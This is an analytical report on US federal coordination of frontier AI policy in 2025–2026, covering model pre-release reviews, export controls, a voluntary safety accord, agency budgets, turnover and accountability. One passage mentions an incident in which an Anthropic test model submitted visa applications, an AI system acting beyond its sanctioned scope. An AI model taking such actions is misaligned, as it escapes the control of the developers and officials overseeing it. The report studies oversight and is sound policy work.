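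Defenders of informal coordination have the opposite complaint, that a statutory AI director would add another layer of bureaucracy. The drug office's history supports them. Drug enforcement officials told GAO in 1999 that ONDCP wanted the same budget information as their department, but in a different format. Customs spent two to three weeks each year pulling the drug items out of its budget. An AI director would make similar demands of nearly every department, and would overlap with ONCD on hacking and with OSTP on research. A president who wants to protect the testing center's budget can already tell OMB to do it.

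That last argument assumes the president wants to. A budget certification is most useful when a department neglects work that Congress cares about and the White House has stopped paying attention, because the director has to put the shortfall in writing. Under the SAFE AI Act, for example, certification could make it harder for a commerce secretary to quietly underfund the new regulator. The coordinator would then be looking after an agency with real powers, as the drug czar has since 1988.

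## Whether a coordinator can make agencies and companies act

The drug czar can at least make a department increase its budget request, a power most White House AI officials lack. Defenders of coordination reply that these officials get results anyway, because agency heads want to keep their jobs and companies want to stay on good terms with the president. The record on agencies mostly supports them. The record on companies is harder to interpret, and the best evidence comes from June 2026, when the government asked OpenAI to hold back a model about two weeks after forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models.

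### Dated work for agencies

Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave more than 50 federal bodies over 100 tasks, most due within a year. The White House published progress reports after 90, 180 and 270 days. In October 2024 it announced that agencies had finished every task due in the first year on time.

Those reports relied on what agencies told the White House, which wanted good news days before an election. GAO independently checked a small part, 13 requirements on managing AI inside government and hiring people who understand it, and reported in September 2024 that agencies had met them all. Stanford researchers who tracked the order line by line also saw quick progress in the first 90 days, though for some tasks their only evidence was the government's own statements.

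Most of the tasks were things an agency could already do alone, such as publishing guidance or appointing a chief AI officer. Some counted as finished even though little had changed outside the government. The order gave Commerce 90 days to propose a rule requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large AI models on their computers. Commerce proposed the rule on time, in January 2024, but never finalized it. That September it proposed another rule, which would have put frontier developers' reports to Commerce on a regular schedule, but it had not finalized that rule when Trump revoked the order.

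Earlier efforts fared much worse. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford examined two of Trump's first-term AI orders and a 2020 act on AI in government, which together set 45 requirements. From public information, they could confirm that agencies had met fewer than 40% of them. Agencies may have done some work without publishing it, so the comparison with Biden's order is rough. The comparison is clearer for guidance on agencies' use of AI. The 2020 act required OMB to issue this guidance by the autumn of 2021, and OMB missed that date by about two and a half years. Biden's order then gave OMB 150 days to write guidance on the same subject, and OMB published it on the 150th day.

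So a statute that nobody was pushing achieved less than an order backed by a deputy chief of staff. This is good evidence for the defenders of coordination, at least for work within an agency's existing powers.

Officials also met the main deadline in Trump's June 2026 order, which gave them 60 days to design a framework for reviewing frontier models. A White House official said they finished by August 1, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Around the same time, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a program that coordinates the use of AI to find software weaknesses, The Next Web reported. Both projects were mainly tasks for the government itself.

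### One model's path through the June order

The order had the Treasury, the NSA and CISA design the review. They had to consult the chief of staff (through the national cyber director), the president's science adviser and Commerce's standards agency. A postponed May draft would have let the government keep a model for 90 days, compared with 30 in the signed order, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

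A company that has nearly finished a powerful model would go through the following steps, going by the text in the Federal Register.

1. The company decides whether to ask the government if its model counts as a "covered frontier model". Nothing obliges it to ask.
2. The director of the NSA makes that decision, after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and others at the Pentagon. He relies on a classified benchmark of the model's skill at hacking and related work.
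3. If the model qualifies, the company decides whether to hand it over. It can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. Officials test the model. The order doesn't name the testers.
5. The company and the government choose the trusted partners together.
6. The company releases the model when it wants to.

Only the company can refuse at any of these steps. If testers discovered on the 29th day that a model could break into a power grid's control systems, they could warn the company and the White House, but the order contains no procedure for a bad result. To stop the release, someone would have to use a power from another law. The benchmark is also narrow, so a model that hacked poorly but could help design a pathogen would not be covered.

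The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside has the expertise to catch his errors. The order actually has the three bodies set the threshold together, but the NSA's view will probably prevail because it has far more hackers than the Treasury. The federation wants federally funded research centers, which take no money from AI developers, to act as outside assessors, with cleared officials keeping the final decision. That decision would still only be about whether a model deserves a review.

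A company that does not take part faces no penalty, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warned clients that it might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources, or becoming a trusted partner for other companies' models. These are good reasons for a developer that sells to the Pentagon to take part, but they matter less to one that relies on subscriptions.

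Officials never published the framework, but some of its contents leaked. It reportedly covers models that are closed (the developer keeps the weights private), match the state of the art, and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined the last two conditions (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Companies should submit a model when it is close to launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access and limits even the company's own staff.

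That last condition is the most demanding in the framework. Much of the trouble in 2026 came from models that companies were still testing or using internally, and a company that accepts the condition gives up some use of its best model for up to a month. It's surprising that companies agreed to this without a law. But the framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download, including those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot that worry Washington most. An American licensing agency could not make a Chinese laboratory submit a model either, though with the right statute it might restrict American companies that host Chinese models.

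Secrecy also limits whom a coordinator can persuade. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that heard the details of the White House's framework for testing AI models at an August 4 meeting there (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the text was still unpublished. A small developer that wasn't at the meeting would have to volunteer without having read the terms.

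### How the reviews ended up at Commerce

Within weeks of the order, Commerce was central to the reviews because it had people who could test a model and a legal power that companies feared.

The testers came from CAISI. On May 5, a month before the order, Commerce announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI to test their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Horizon notes that the NSA's AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations, so the division of labor in the order overlapped to some degree with the one in practice.

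The legal power behind Lutnick's June 12 letter came from export law. Officials had found a way to misuse Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic thought they were exaggerating, because researchers could get the same behavior from older models and from a Chinese one, according to Techopedia. It still disabled both models that night, Kahn (2026) reported. No White House adviser has achieved anything similar with a frontier developer.

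The controls also gave Commerce leverage. It first let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5. Anthropic meanwhile retrained a classifier that screens requests, and CAISI confirmed that it blocked the troublesome technique in more than 99% of attempts. Lutnick then lifted the controls, 18 days after imposing them. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had agreed in return to look proactively for security problems. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

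OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on June 24, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* says more bluntly that Lutnick called Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval. No law required that approval. The next day Altman told his staff that OpenAI would limit the launch, but that this was "not our preferred long term model".

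On June 26, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 organizations, after telling the federal government who they were. CAISI's staff tested the model directly, according to the news site AlgeriaTech, and 12 days later the administration ended the restrictions. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), Altman described "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Bessent.

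OpenAI said the government had given it a green light, but *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (Axios, 2026) reports that a White House official denied this, saying OpenAI had never needed permission. If GPT-5.6 had then caused serious damage, OpenAI could have pointed to the government's approval, and the White House could have answered that it never gave any.

Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release in July, Forlini reports. The government also examined models from two other frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, that summer. In August, officials still planned to have people from several agencies run the reviews, according to Nolan, but CAISI, now CAISSI, kept doing much of the work. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as the industry's "primary point of contact"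 in the government.

The White House had drafted an order that gave the Treasury and the NSA a prominent role, but the work moved to the department that had the testers and the export letter. Existing staff and legal authority seem to matter more than who drafts an order.

### The September accord and its dates

On September 29, Trump signed an accord on AI safety with SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the Commerce Department, did not sign. The accord has four layers of control: technical safeguards on the models, an internal team that monitors safety, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The companies choose the people and write the standards at every layer.

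The accord had no dates. For the first weeks, the Super Intelligence Force dealt mainly with incidents, such as the Anthropic test model's visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the force's demand that companies report and immediately fix such behavior a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

On December 3 the force's leaders met the six companies and agreed deadlines with them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments the White House published that evening. The right-hand column below is an assessment of how easily an outsider could tell if a company missed one.

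| Deadline | Commitment | Could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Hardly; a company could rename a team it already has |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company names the auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Only if the company publishes them |
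| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | No; the company only has to aim |

The auditor is the firmest item on the list, but, as Stan notes, the auditors have no date by which they must finish. The published list also doesn't specify what they should examine. An auditor who starts on December 31 and reports in 2028 would satisfy it, as would one who only checked whether the safety team held its meetings. Several signatories already used outside evaluators before the accord, so the deadline may change little for them.

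Nothing happens automatically if a company misses a date, because the accord carries no penalties (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

If the FTC under Andrew Ferguson treated a missed deadline as deception, it would have a difficult case. The commission would have to show that a promise was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and mattered to their choices, and few people choose a chatbot based on when its maker hired an auditor. The companies could also argue that they never made these promises to customers, since the White House published them on its own social media account. Even if the FTC won, it usually couldn't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It would get an order, and could seek penalties if the company then broke it.

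The dates are still an achievement. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", which seems fair. Biden's voluntary pledges of July 2023 had no comparable timetable, while the task force got one about nine weeks after the signing. An agency that wanted to require outside audits could easily need two years to write the rule and defend it in court. If all six companies have serious auditors at work by February, defenders of coordination will be able to argue that asking was faster than regulating, though that argument will depend on what the auditors see and whether anybody in government learns what they found.

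### A request to stop research

In early December, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (summarized in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both told the US government before telling the public.

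The NSA has a strong position inside the government. Its director is the "National Manager" for the security of classified and military networks, and on December 2 the agency urged the most sensitive networks to move faster to encryption that should resist quantum computers. But it has no similar responsibility for what mathematicians at a private company work on, so there it was in much the same position as a czar, despite being a large agency with its own staff and money.

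The companies gave it part of what it wanted. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on December 5, said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They didn't announce a pause.

Keeping the results secret did the companies little harm and protected them from blame if criminals exploited the flaws. Stopping the research would have meant giving up work in which they were competing with each other, and they had a respectable reason to continue. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a pause by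 two American companies would mainly have delayed the people trying to repair the damage. The NSA may have had better reasons than the public knows, and the two sides may have agreed on more in private. But from what became public, the companies appear to have gone along with the parts of the request that suited them.

### Asking with a threat in the background

Companies cooperated before anyone threatened them. In April, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview on its own initiative and briefed officials about it. The May testing agreements came five weeks before the export letter. An unnamed source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic lost its models. This is plausible, though the source may well have been close to OpenAI, which would rather look responsible than frightened. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models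 before release, although it has no power to require this, and Levi and colleagues describe its role as more institutionalized than the American one. A competent, lasting testing body can evidently get considerable cooperation without legal powers.

Testing costs a company little and is often useful to it, since government hackers may find flaws that its own staff missed, but delay is expensive. In the public record of 2026, the government got two frontier developers to delay or withdraw a commercial product against their wishes. Anthropic did so under a legal order, and OpenAI did so at the request of the official who had signed that order 12 days earlier. The same request from David Sacks or the director of OSTP probably wouldn't have had the same effect.

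A single case can't prove this. OpenAI might have agreed to a two-week delay anyway, because two weeks is short and launching over officials' objections would have been awkward. But Altman told his staff that he didn't like the arrangement, and the company got no obvious benefit from it.

If the threat is what worked, it worked despite a weak legal basis. Harvard Law Review compared the other powers that the administration might have used against Fable and found no single law that clearly supports such an order. Treasury sanctions already cover some cloud services, for example, but the emergency law that authorizes them bars controls on "informational materials", which may well include a chatbot's answers. Export rules have a similar exception for software already in wide circulation, so they would be least useful against a model whose weights are free to download.

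Anthropic never challenged any of this in court. A lawsuit would probably have lasted longer than the 18 days its models were offline and damaged its relations with the department that could lift the controls. An order of doubtful legality can therefore work very well on a company that needs a quick resolution. The effect would fade if a developer more willing to fight sued and won, because companies would then take later calls from officials less seriously.

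Companies don't much like being governed this way either. After the June letter, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Altman's memo asked for "a more sustainable approach". Companies may have their own motives for wanting written rules, but these two had just learned that without them, they might not hear of an objection until the eve of a launch.

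A coordinator who relies on someone else's power also doesn't control when they use it. Commerce, for example, sent the June letter without interagency review. Jay Clayton has no authority to send such a letter himself. To impose consequences on a company for missing a deadline, he would have to persuade the Commerce secretary, Ferguson or the president to act, and they may have other business with the company at the time.

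## How much staff, money and continuity coordinators have had

A coordinator who works by persuasion needs staff to check whether agencies and companies kept their promises, and must still be in the job when the deadline comes. Critics say White House offices are too small and change leaders too often to do this. Defenders can answer that agencies have also been shrinking and losing their leaders.

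### Budgets and staff

OSTP had about $8 million in 2025 and the equivalent of 24 full-time employees on its own payroll, according to the White House's *Executive Office of the President* (2026), a set of tables in Trump's budget request for fiscal 2027. A Senate committee recommended $7,965,000 for 2026, the same as in 2025, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). Trump requested the same amount for 2027, although OSTP had in the meantime taken on overseeing the Action Plan and coordinating the Genesis Mission. NAIIO has no appropriation of its own, so whatever it spends comes from OSTP's $8 million or from other agencies.

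Congress gave ONCD $22 million for 2025, but the office committed $12 million and let $9 million lapse. It had no confirmed director until two months before the fiscal year ended, which probably explains part of the underspending. FedScoop reported that Congress agreed on $20 million for 2026. In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the White House asked for $17.1 million for 2027. Two months later, Trump's order gave ONCD a part in nearly every step of the government's response.

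The table compares these offices with CAISSI, its British counterpart and two safety agencies of the kind critics cite. The figures for the two safety agencies are approximate.

| Body | Money per fiscal year | Own staff |
|---|---|---|
| OSTP | $8 million (2025 and 2026; same request for 2027) | 24 in 2025; 33 planned for 2026 |
| NAIIO | None of its own | From OSTP and other agencies |
| ONCD | $22 million (2025); $20 million (2026); $17 million requested (2027) | 40 in 2025; 55 planned for 2026 |
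| NSC staff | $19 million (2025 and 2026); $14 million requested (2027) | 61 in 2025; 55 planned for 2026; others on loan |
| CAISSI | $10 million (2026) | "Tiny", according to ABC News |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | About $80 million (2026) | More than 100 technical staff |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | More than $1 billion (2025), over half of it grants to states | About 550 after cuts in 2025 |
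| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About $940 million (2025) | About 2,800 |

The White House figures leave out people on loan from other agencies, who can outnumber the staff on the payroll. In May 2025 the White House put about 100 NSC staff on leave, more than the NSC had on its own payroll that year. OSTP had around 140 people in early 2022, under Biden, on an appropriation no bigger than today's. A president who cares about a subject can therefore build a sizable team quickly without asking Congress. The team can also shrink quickly, because agencies can recall their people and the next president can send them back.

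The Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends about 25 times as much as OSTP, ONCD and CAISI combined, and most of the work those three do is unrelated to testing frontier models. But an AI regulator wouldn't need the commission's 2,800 people, because the commission oversees more than 90 power reactors and thousands of users of radioactive material, while only a handful of companies build frontier AI.

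Britain's AI Security Institute is a better comparison. It does much the same job as CAISI with about eight times the money, and it can't compel companies either. So a government can pay for serious testing without first creating a regulator, and Congress and two administrations have chosen to give the American center little money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase the center's funding.

A statute could add a source of income. By law, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it licenses. Similar fees on a few AI developers could easily fund a testing center several times the size of CAISI, but only Congress can authorize them. A White House office that took money from the companies it was coordinating would also have a conflict of interest.

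White House offices can have hundreds of employees. The budget that would cut ONCD would raise funding for the US Trade Representative's office, also part of the president's executive office, from $59 million in 2025 to $95 million in 2027, and its staff from about 200 to about 300. OMB would grow from 500 employees to 645. Trump has put money into the White House offices that matter most to him, which as of April did not include those coordinating AI and cyber.

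### How long the officials stayed

Of the officials who have led some part of White House AI policy since 2021 and then left, only one stayed for a full presidential term. The table shows time in the AI-related role, to about the nearest month.

| Official | Role | Time in role | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynne Parker | NAIIO director | 19 months | Left in August 2022 |
| Eric Lander | OSTP director | 8 months | Resigned over his treatment of staff |
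| Alondra Nelson | Acting OSTP head | 8 months | Senate confirmed a successor |
| Arati Prabhakar | OSTP director | 27 months | Change of president |
| Tarun Chhabra | NSC technology director | 48 months | Change of president |
| Bruce Reed | Chair, White House AI Council | 15 months | Change of president |
| Ben Buchanan | Special adviser on AI | Between one and two years | Change of president |
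| David Sacks | AI and crypto czar | 14 months | Post ended |
| Sriram Krishnan | Senior policy adviser on AI | 17 months | Left to start an institute |
| Susie Wiles | Chief of staff, as working AI coordinator | 8 months | Moved to Trump's political operation |
| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director | 15 months | Left in November 2026 |
| Michael Kratsios | OSTP director | 20 months so far | Still in office |
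| Jay Clayton | Chair, Super Intelligence Force | 2 months so far | Still in office |

The median tenure of the 11 White House AI officials who have left is 15 months. The SAFE AI Act would give its new regulator 18 months to get ready, so a typical official would leave before the regulator began its work. Sacks served for 14 months but could work only 130 days a year. The government dealt with Mythos, the export letter and GPT-5.6 during the roughly six months when his job was vacant.

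Kratsios is the main counterexample, because his years in Trump's first term give him more experience of White House technology policy than anyone else in the table. But that continuity depends on him and Trump, and it lapsed for the four years between Trump's terms.

Agency heads often have short tenures too, but when one leaves, the career staff who know the files usually stay. A czar often has no such staff. A czar is easier to replace, however, because the president can fill the job in a day without a Senate vote. Trump could have replaced Sacks in March 2026 but didn't.

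### What became of the 2023 order

Four of the people in the table left at the same time in January 2025, and Trump revoked the executive order they had been carrying out. Most of the first year's tasks were done by then, but the unfinished and recurring work fared worse.

Commerce never finalized its two proposed rules. It could have kept demanding reports from frontier developers under the Defense Production Act, but there is no public sign that it did.

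The order required agencies responsible for critical infrastructure to assess at least once a year how AI might endanger their sectors. GAO reviewed the first round in December 2024 and found that none of the assessments had fully evaluated the level of risk. It recommended that Homeland Security improve its guidance, and the department agreed. A month later the order was revoked, which ended the requirement to repeat the assessments.

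Because AI might help someone design a pathogen, the order required OSTP to write a framework under which federally funded laboratories would buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. OSTP published it in 2024. In May 2025 a new Trump order directed OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but OSTP had not published a new version when the deadline passed in August. Most of the people who had worked on the first framework had left by then.

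Other parts of the program survived. In April 2025, OMB replaced Biden's guidance on agencies' own use of AI with a version that kept the chief AI officers and required extra checks on high-impact uses. Trump had ordered OMB in January to revise the guidance, and the 2020 act on AI in government requires such guidance whoever is president. A pilot program that gives academic researchers computing power also continued, because the National Science Foundation ran it with its own money. The AI Safety Institute continued under a new name and new instructions because it was part of the Commerce Department.

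Not all of this can fairly be blamed on coordination. Trump had campaigned on revoking the order, and a new president is entitled to change policy. Finished rules might not have lasted either, since Commerce dropped its completed rule on AI exports four months after publishing it. But better risk assessments for power grids, which nobody had campaigned against, lapsed because their only legal basis was an order that also contained things Trump disliked.

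### November 2026

The next break came mid-presidency. On November 6, 2026, days after Republicans lost control of Congress in the midterms, Trump announced that Wiles would leave to work on what he called the "Trump Political Operation". Stephen Miller, a deputy chief of staff, took over the following Monday, Whisnant reported.

Several technology failures followed that month, including a nationwide halt to flights, a global Outlook outage and disruptions to the NSA's classified network. Officials said they had no evidence of a coordinated attack. On November 18 Clayton told a House committee that the causes appeared to be unrelated technical problems and system upgrades.

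The next day Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Cairncross was leaving as national cyber director. Their sources described the parting as amicable. They said he didn't want to serve another two years, and that leaving then gave the White House time to get a successor confirmed before Democrats took over the Senate in January. Matishak heard that Miller had pushed for the departure because he thought Cairncross lacked the credentials. Cairncross had come to the job from Republican politics, without formal cybersecurity experience. Both accounts may be partly true, since officials who lose an argument with the chief of staff often say they were already planning to leave.

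ONCD lost the man who had held technical meetings with Anthropic's leaders over the summer, after the export letter took the company's models offline. His head of policy, Thomas Lind, had already left in June and joined OpenAI in October. Horizon had noticed other AI specialists leaving the office around the time Lind did. A successor can read any minutes of those meetings, but will find it harder to tell which assurances Anthropic's engineers seemed sure of.

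The first reports named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting director. By November 23 the plan had changed. Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*, reported that Trump would nominate Davies for the permanent post and that Clayton would run the office, with Davies as a senior adviser, until the Senate confirmed her.

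Clayton therefore held three jobs at once, as intelligence director since August, AI czar since October and acting cyber director since that week. A former CISA official suggested that the reshuffle could give him more influence over cyber decisions (Sabin, 2026, *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*). It also meant that all three posts would become vacant on the same day if he resigned.

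The Information described this situation as a "void" in AI and cyber policy. One former official told Sabin that "we have no cyber leadership team in place" and blamed constant turnover going back to Trump's first term. Another expected the administration to cede the public narrative to the companies. These critics were anonymous, and several had left an agency that the administration had cut hard, so they had reason to criticize it strongly. A senior administration official answered that Clayton's jobs overlapped and that he had already been working closely with ONCD, the NSC and the NSA as AI czar.

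The evidence since then favors the administration on one point, that someone was still getting AI developers to come to meetings despite what was missing. On December 3, ten days after Clayton took the third job, his task force agreed on its first deadlines with the six companies.

ONCD has a statute, so when Cairncross left, the office still had money for 2026 and a defined job, and federal vacancies law let Trump put Clayton, a Senate-confirmed official, in charge within days. Clayton automatically took on the roles that the June order gives the national cyber director. Wiles's job of deciding which department handled which part of AI was unwritten and had no similar protection. Miller, best known for immigration policy, may have taken it over, or Clayton may have absorbed it, but no document assigns it to either of them.

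### Agencies without heads

CAISI has had a less stable year than any of the White House offices. In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired a director for the center and fired him within days, according to ABC News. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and gave no reason, according to *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026). The head of the center's parent institute has also been its acting director since then.

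CAISSI's testers and its agreements with companies outlasted two directors, whereas Sacks's departure left no office behind. The center signed its May agreements with three more developers a few weeks after the firing, and it kept doing much of the review work after Fall left. It managed this without a statute because it is part of a department with a payroll. A defender of coordination could still fairly question whether an agency offers more continuity. A secretary who wanted to close CAISSI or turn it into something else would face few obstacles, and Lutnick has already rewritten its instructions once.

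Establishing a White House coordinator by statute can give the office very little protection. In 2008 Congress created an intellectual property enforcement coordinator, subject to Senate confirmation, in the president's executive office. The post still exists in law, but the White House budget tables show two employees there in 2025, no appropriation for 2026 and no funding request for 2027.

The 2018 law in which Congress created CISA has kept the agency in existence but has not kept its staff or leadership stable. By mid-2026 it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, Horizon found. Defense One (2025) reported that CISA planned to cut 35 positions and $70 million from its National Risk Management Center, which leads its assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure. For 2027 the White House proposed cutting CISA by about another $700 million,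 which the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee called reckless, according to Government Executive (2026).

Senate confirmation has made the leadership problem worse in one respect, by prolonging the vacancy. Trump's nominee, the Palantir executive Michael LoSapio, refused at his November hearing to say who won the 2020 presidential election. Republican Thom Tillis and Democrat Ron Wyden then both said they would place holds on his nomination. The senators may well be right about LoSapio, but the holds mean more months under the acting director, Nick Andersen. A White House czar could have started without a hearing or this delay.

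The law preserved CISA's job and powers. The agency was short-staffed and had no confirmed head, but it could still issue the binding directives that Trump's June order called for. It could also rebuild its staff. By November about 400 candidates were going through hiring or clearance, and Andersen planned at least 600 more hires, Sabin reported. Restoring a staff takes much longer than cutting one, and new analysts won't have the contacts at utilities that their predecessors had.

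The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had a Senate-confirmed administrator for less than four months between January 2017 and September 2025. It fell years behind on safety rules that Congress had ordered, and in 2025 it lost more than a quarter of its employees. But in June 2021, under an acting head, it issued a binding order requiring carmakers and technology companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. In December 2023, when it again had no confirmed administrator, its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot led the company to recall about two million cars. CAISI's acting director, with the same career staff and a bigger budget, couldn't have ordered an AI company to report anything.

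## Whether Congress, courts and the public can hold a coordinator to account

When the highway safety agency orders carmakers to report crashes, a carmaker can sue, a committee can question the administrator, and a reporter can ask for the file. People who want an AI agency want the same checks on decisions about frontier models. Defenders of coordination reply with Elena Kagan's argument that a White House aide works for a president whom voters can punish. Both sides simplify the law. How far Congress, the courts and the public can hold a White House official to account depends heavily on which office the official works in and whether the official also holds another post.

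### Getting an adviser to testify

A congressional committee can subpoena almost anyone, but since 1971 the Justice Department has maintained under presidents of both parties that a president's immediate advisers don't have to appear. William Rehnquist, later chief justice, wrote the memo that first set out this position, reasoning that Congress can't summon the president and that his closest aides act as extensions of him.

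Two trial judges have rejected the claim that a president's close advisers can ignore a subpoena to testify before Congress. John Bates did so in 2008, in a case about George W. Bush's former counsel Harriet Miers, and Ketanji Brown Jackson did so in 2019, when the House wanted to hear from Trump's former counsel Don McGahn. No appeals court has settled the question, partly because the two sides tend to make a deal first. McGahn answered questions behind closed doors in June 2021, more than two years after his subpoena and after Trump had left office. An adviser who does appear can still decline particular questions by citing executive privilege, the president's right to keep some advice confidential.

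If an adviser refuses to testify, Congress can hold them in contempt. Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, spent four months in prison in 2024 for defying a subpoena from the House committee that investigated the January 6 attack. But prosecutors brought that case under Joe Biden. A president who told an adviser not to testify is very unlikely to let the Justice Department charge the adviser for refusing.

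Some White House aides testify voluntarily, but others refuse, as Tom Ridge did in 2002 when he was George W. Bush's homeland security adviser. Committees can count on hearing only from AI officials who hold Senate-confirmed jobs. Michael Kratsios testified about the Action Plan in January 2026 as director of OSTP, and Jay Clayton appeared in November as intelligence director. Susie Wiles probably did more than anyone else to decide which department handled what during the summer of the export letter, but she was not required to testify before Congress.

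Democratic committee chairs will have subpoena power from January 2027. They can put Clayton under oath about AI, though he could argue that his work on the Super Intelligence Force is advice to the president. A fight over testimony from Stephen Miller, the new chief of staff, could easily outlast the presidency.

### The ban on four czars

Congress can also refuse to fund a coordinator's post. In April 2011, in the spending deal that averted a government shutdown, it barred the use of funds for the salaries and expenses of four posts that the press called czars, covering health reform, energy and climate, the car industry and urban affairs.

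Barack Obama signed the act and issued a statement about that section. He said that a president has the authority to obtain advice from his own staff, that a law significantly impeding this violates the separation of powers, and that the executive branch would interpret the ban in a way that preserved his authority, which in effect meant the ban would not bind him. As a candidate, he had criticized Bush for using signing statements to get around Congress.

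The dispute over the ban never had to be settled, because most of the people who had made the jobs well known had already left them. Nancy-Ann DeParle, the health czar, had become a deputy chief of staff three months earlier, and she remained on the White House payroll under a title the ban didn't cover.

A similar ban on an "AI czar" would be even easier to avoid, because David Sacks had money from his venture firm while he was czar and Clayton is paid as intelligence director. Congress could more easily hurt OSTP by cutting its $8 million in funding, but that would punish the wrong people, since OSTP is the White House AI office that already has a Senate-confirmed head who testifies.

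### Who has to open their files

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request an agency's records and sue if the agency refuses. In 1974 Congress extended the definition of "agency" to the Executive Office of the President, but the accompanying report excluded the president's personal staff and any unit whose sole function is to advise and assist him. The Supreme Court adopted that reading in 1980. FOIA's coverage of a White House office therefore depends on whether the office does something besides advising, with authority of its own.

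OSTP's predecessor did not qualify for the exemption. In *Soucie v. David* (1971), two citizens sought a report that a panel of scientists had written for Richard Nixon's Office of Science and Technology about a proposed supersonic passenger plane. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the office was an agency because, besides advising Nixon, it evaluated the government's research programs, a job it had taken over from the National Science Foundation. OSTP, which succeeded the office in 1976, answers FOIA requests. In 2016 the same court ruled that OSTP's director, John Holdren, could not keep work emails out of reach of those requests by storing them in an outside organization's account. Holdren was overseeing Obama's AI reports that year.

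In *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1996), the court ruled two to one that the NSC was not an agency subject to FOIA, although the NSC had been processing FOIA requests for years. The case grew out of a journalist's attempt to stop the Reagan White House from erasing its emails. The court weighed how closely the staff worked with the president, whether it had a structure of its own, and what authority it held. The NSC has a structure, but the president chairs it, its staff works for him through the national security adviser, and the judges found no substantial authority that it exercised independently of him.

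| Body | Must it answer FOIA requests? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chief of staff, most czars | No | President's personal staff |
| NSC staff | No | Advises and assists the president |
| OSTP | Yes | Also evaluates federal research |
| OMB | Yes | Has legal powers over agencies |
| Drug czar's office | Yes | Has statutory duties over agency budgets |
| Super Intelligence Force | Probably not | A group of officials advising the president |
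| CAISSI | Yes | Part of the Commerce Department |

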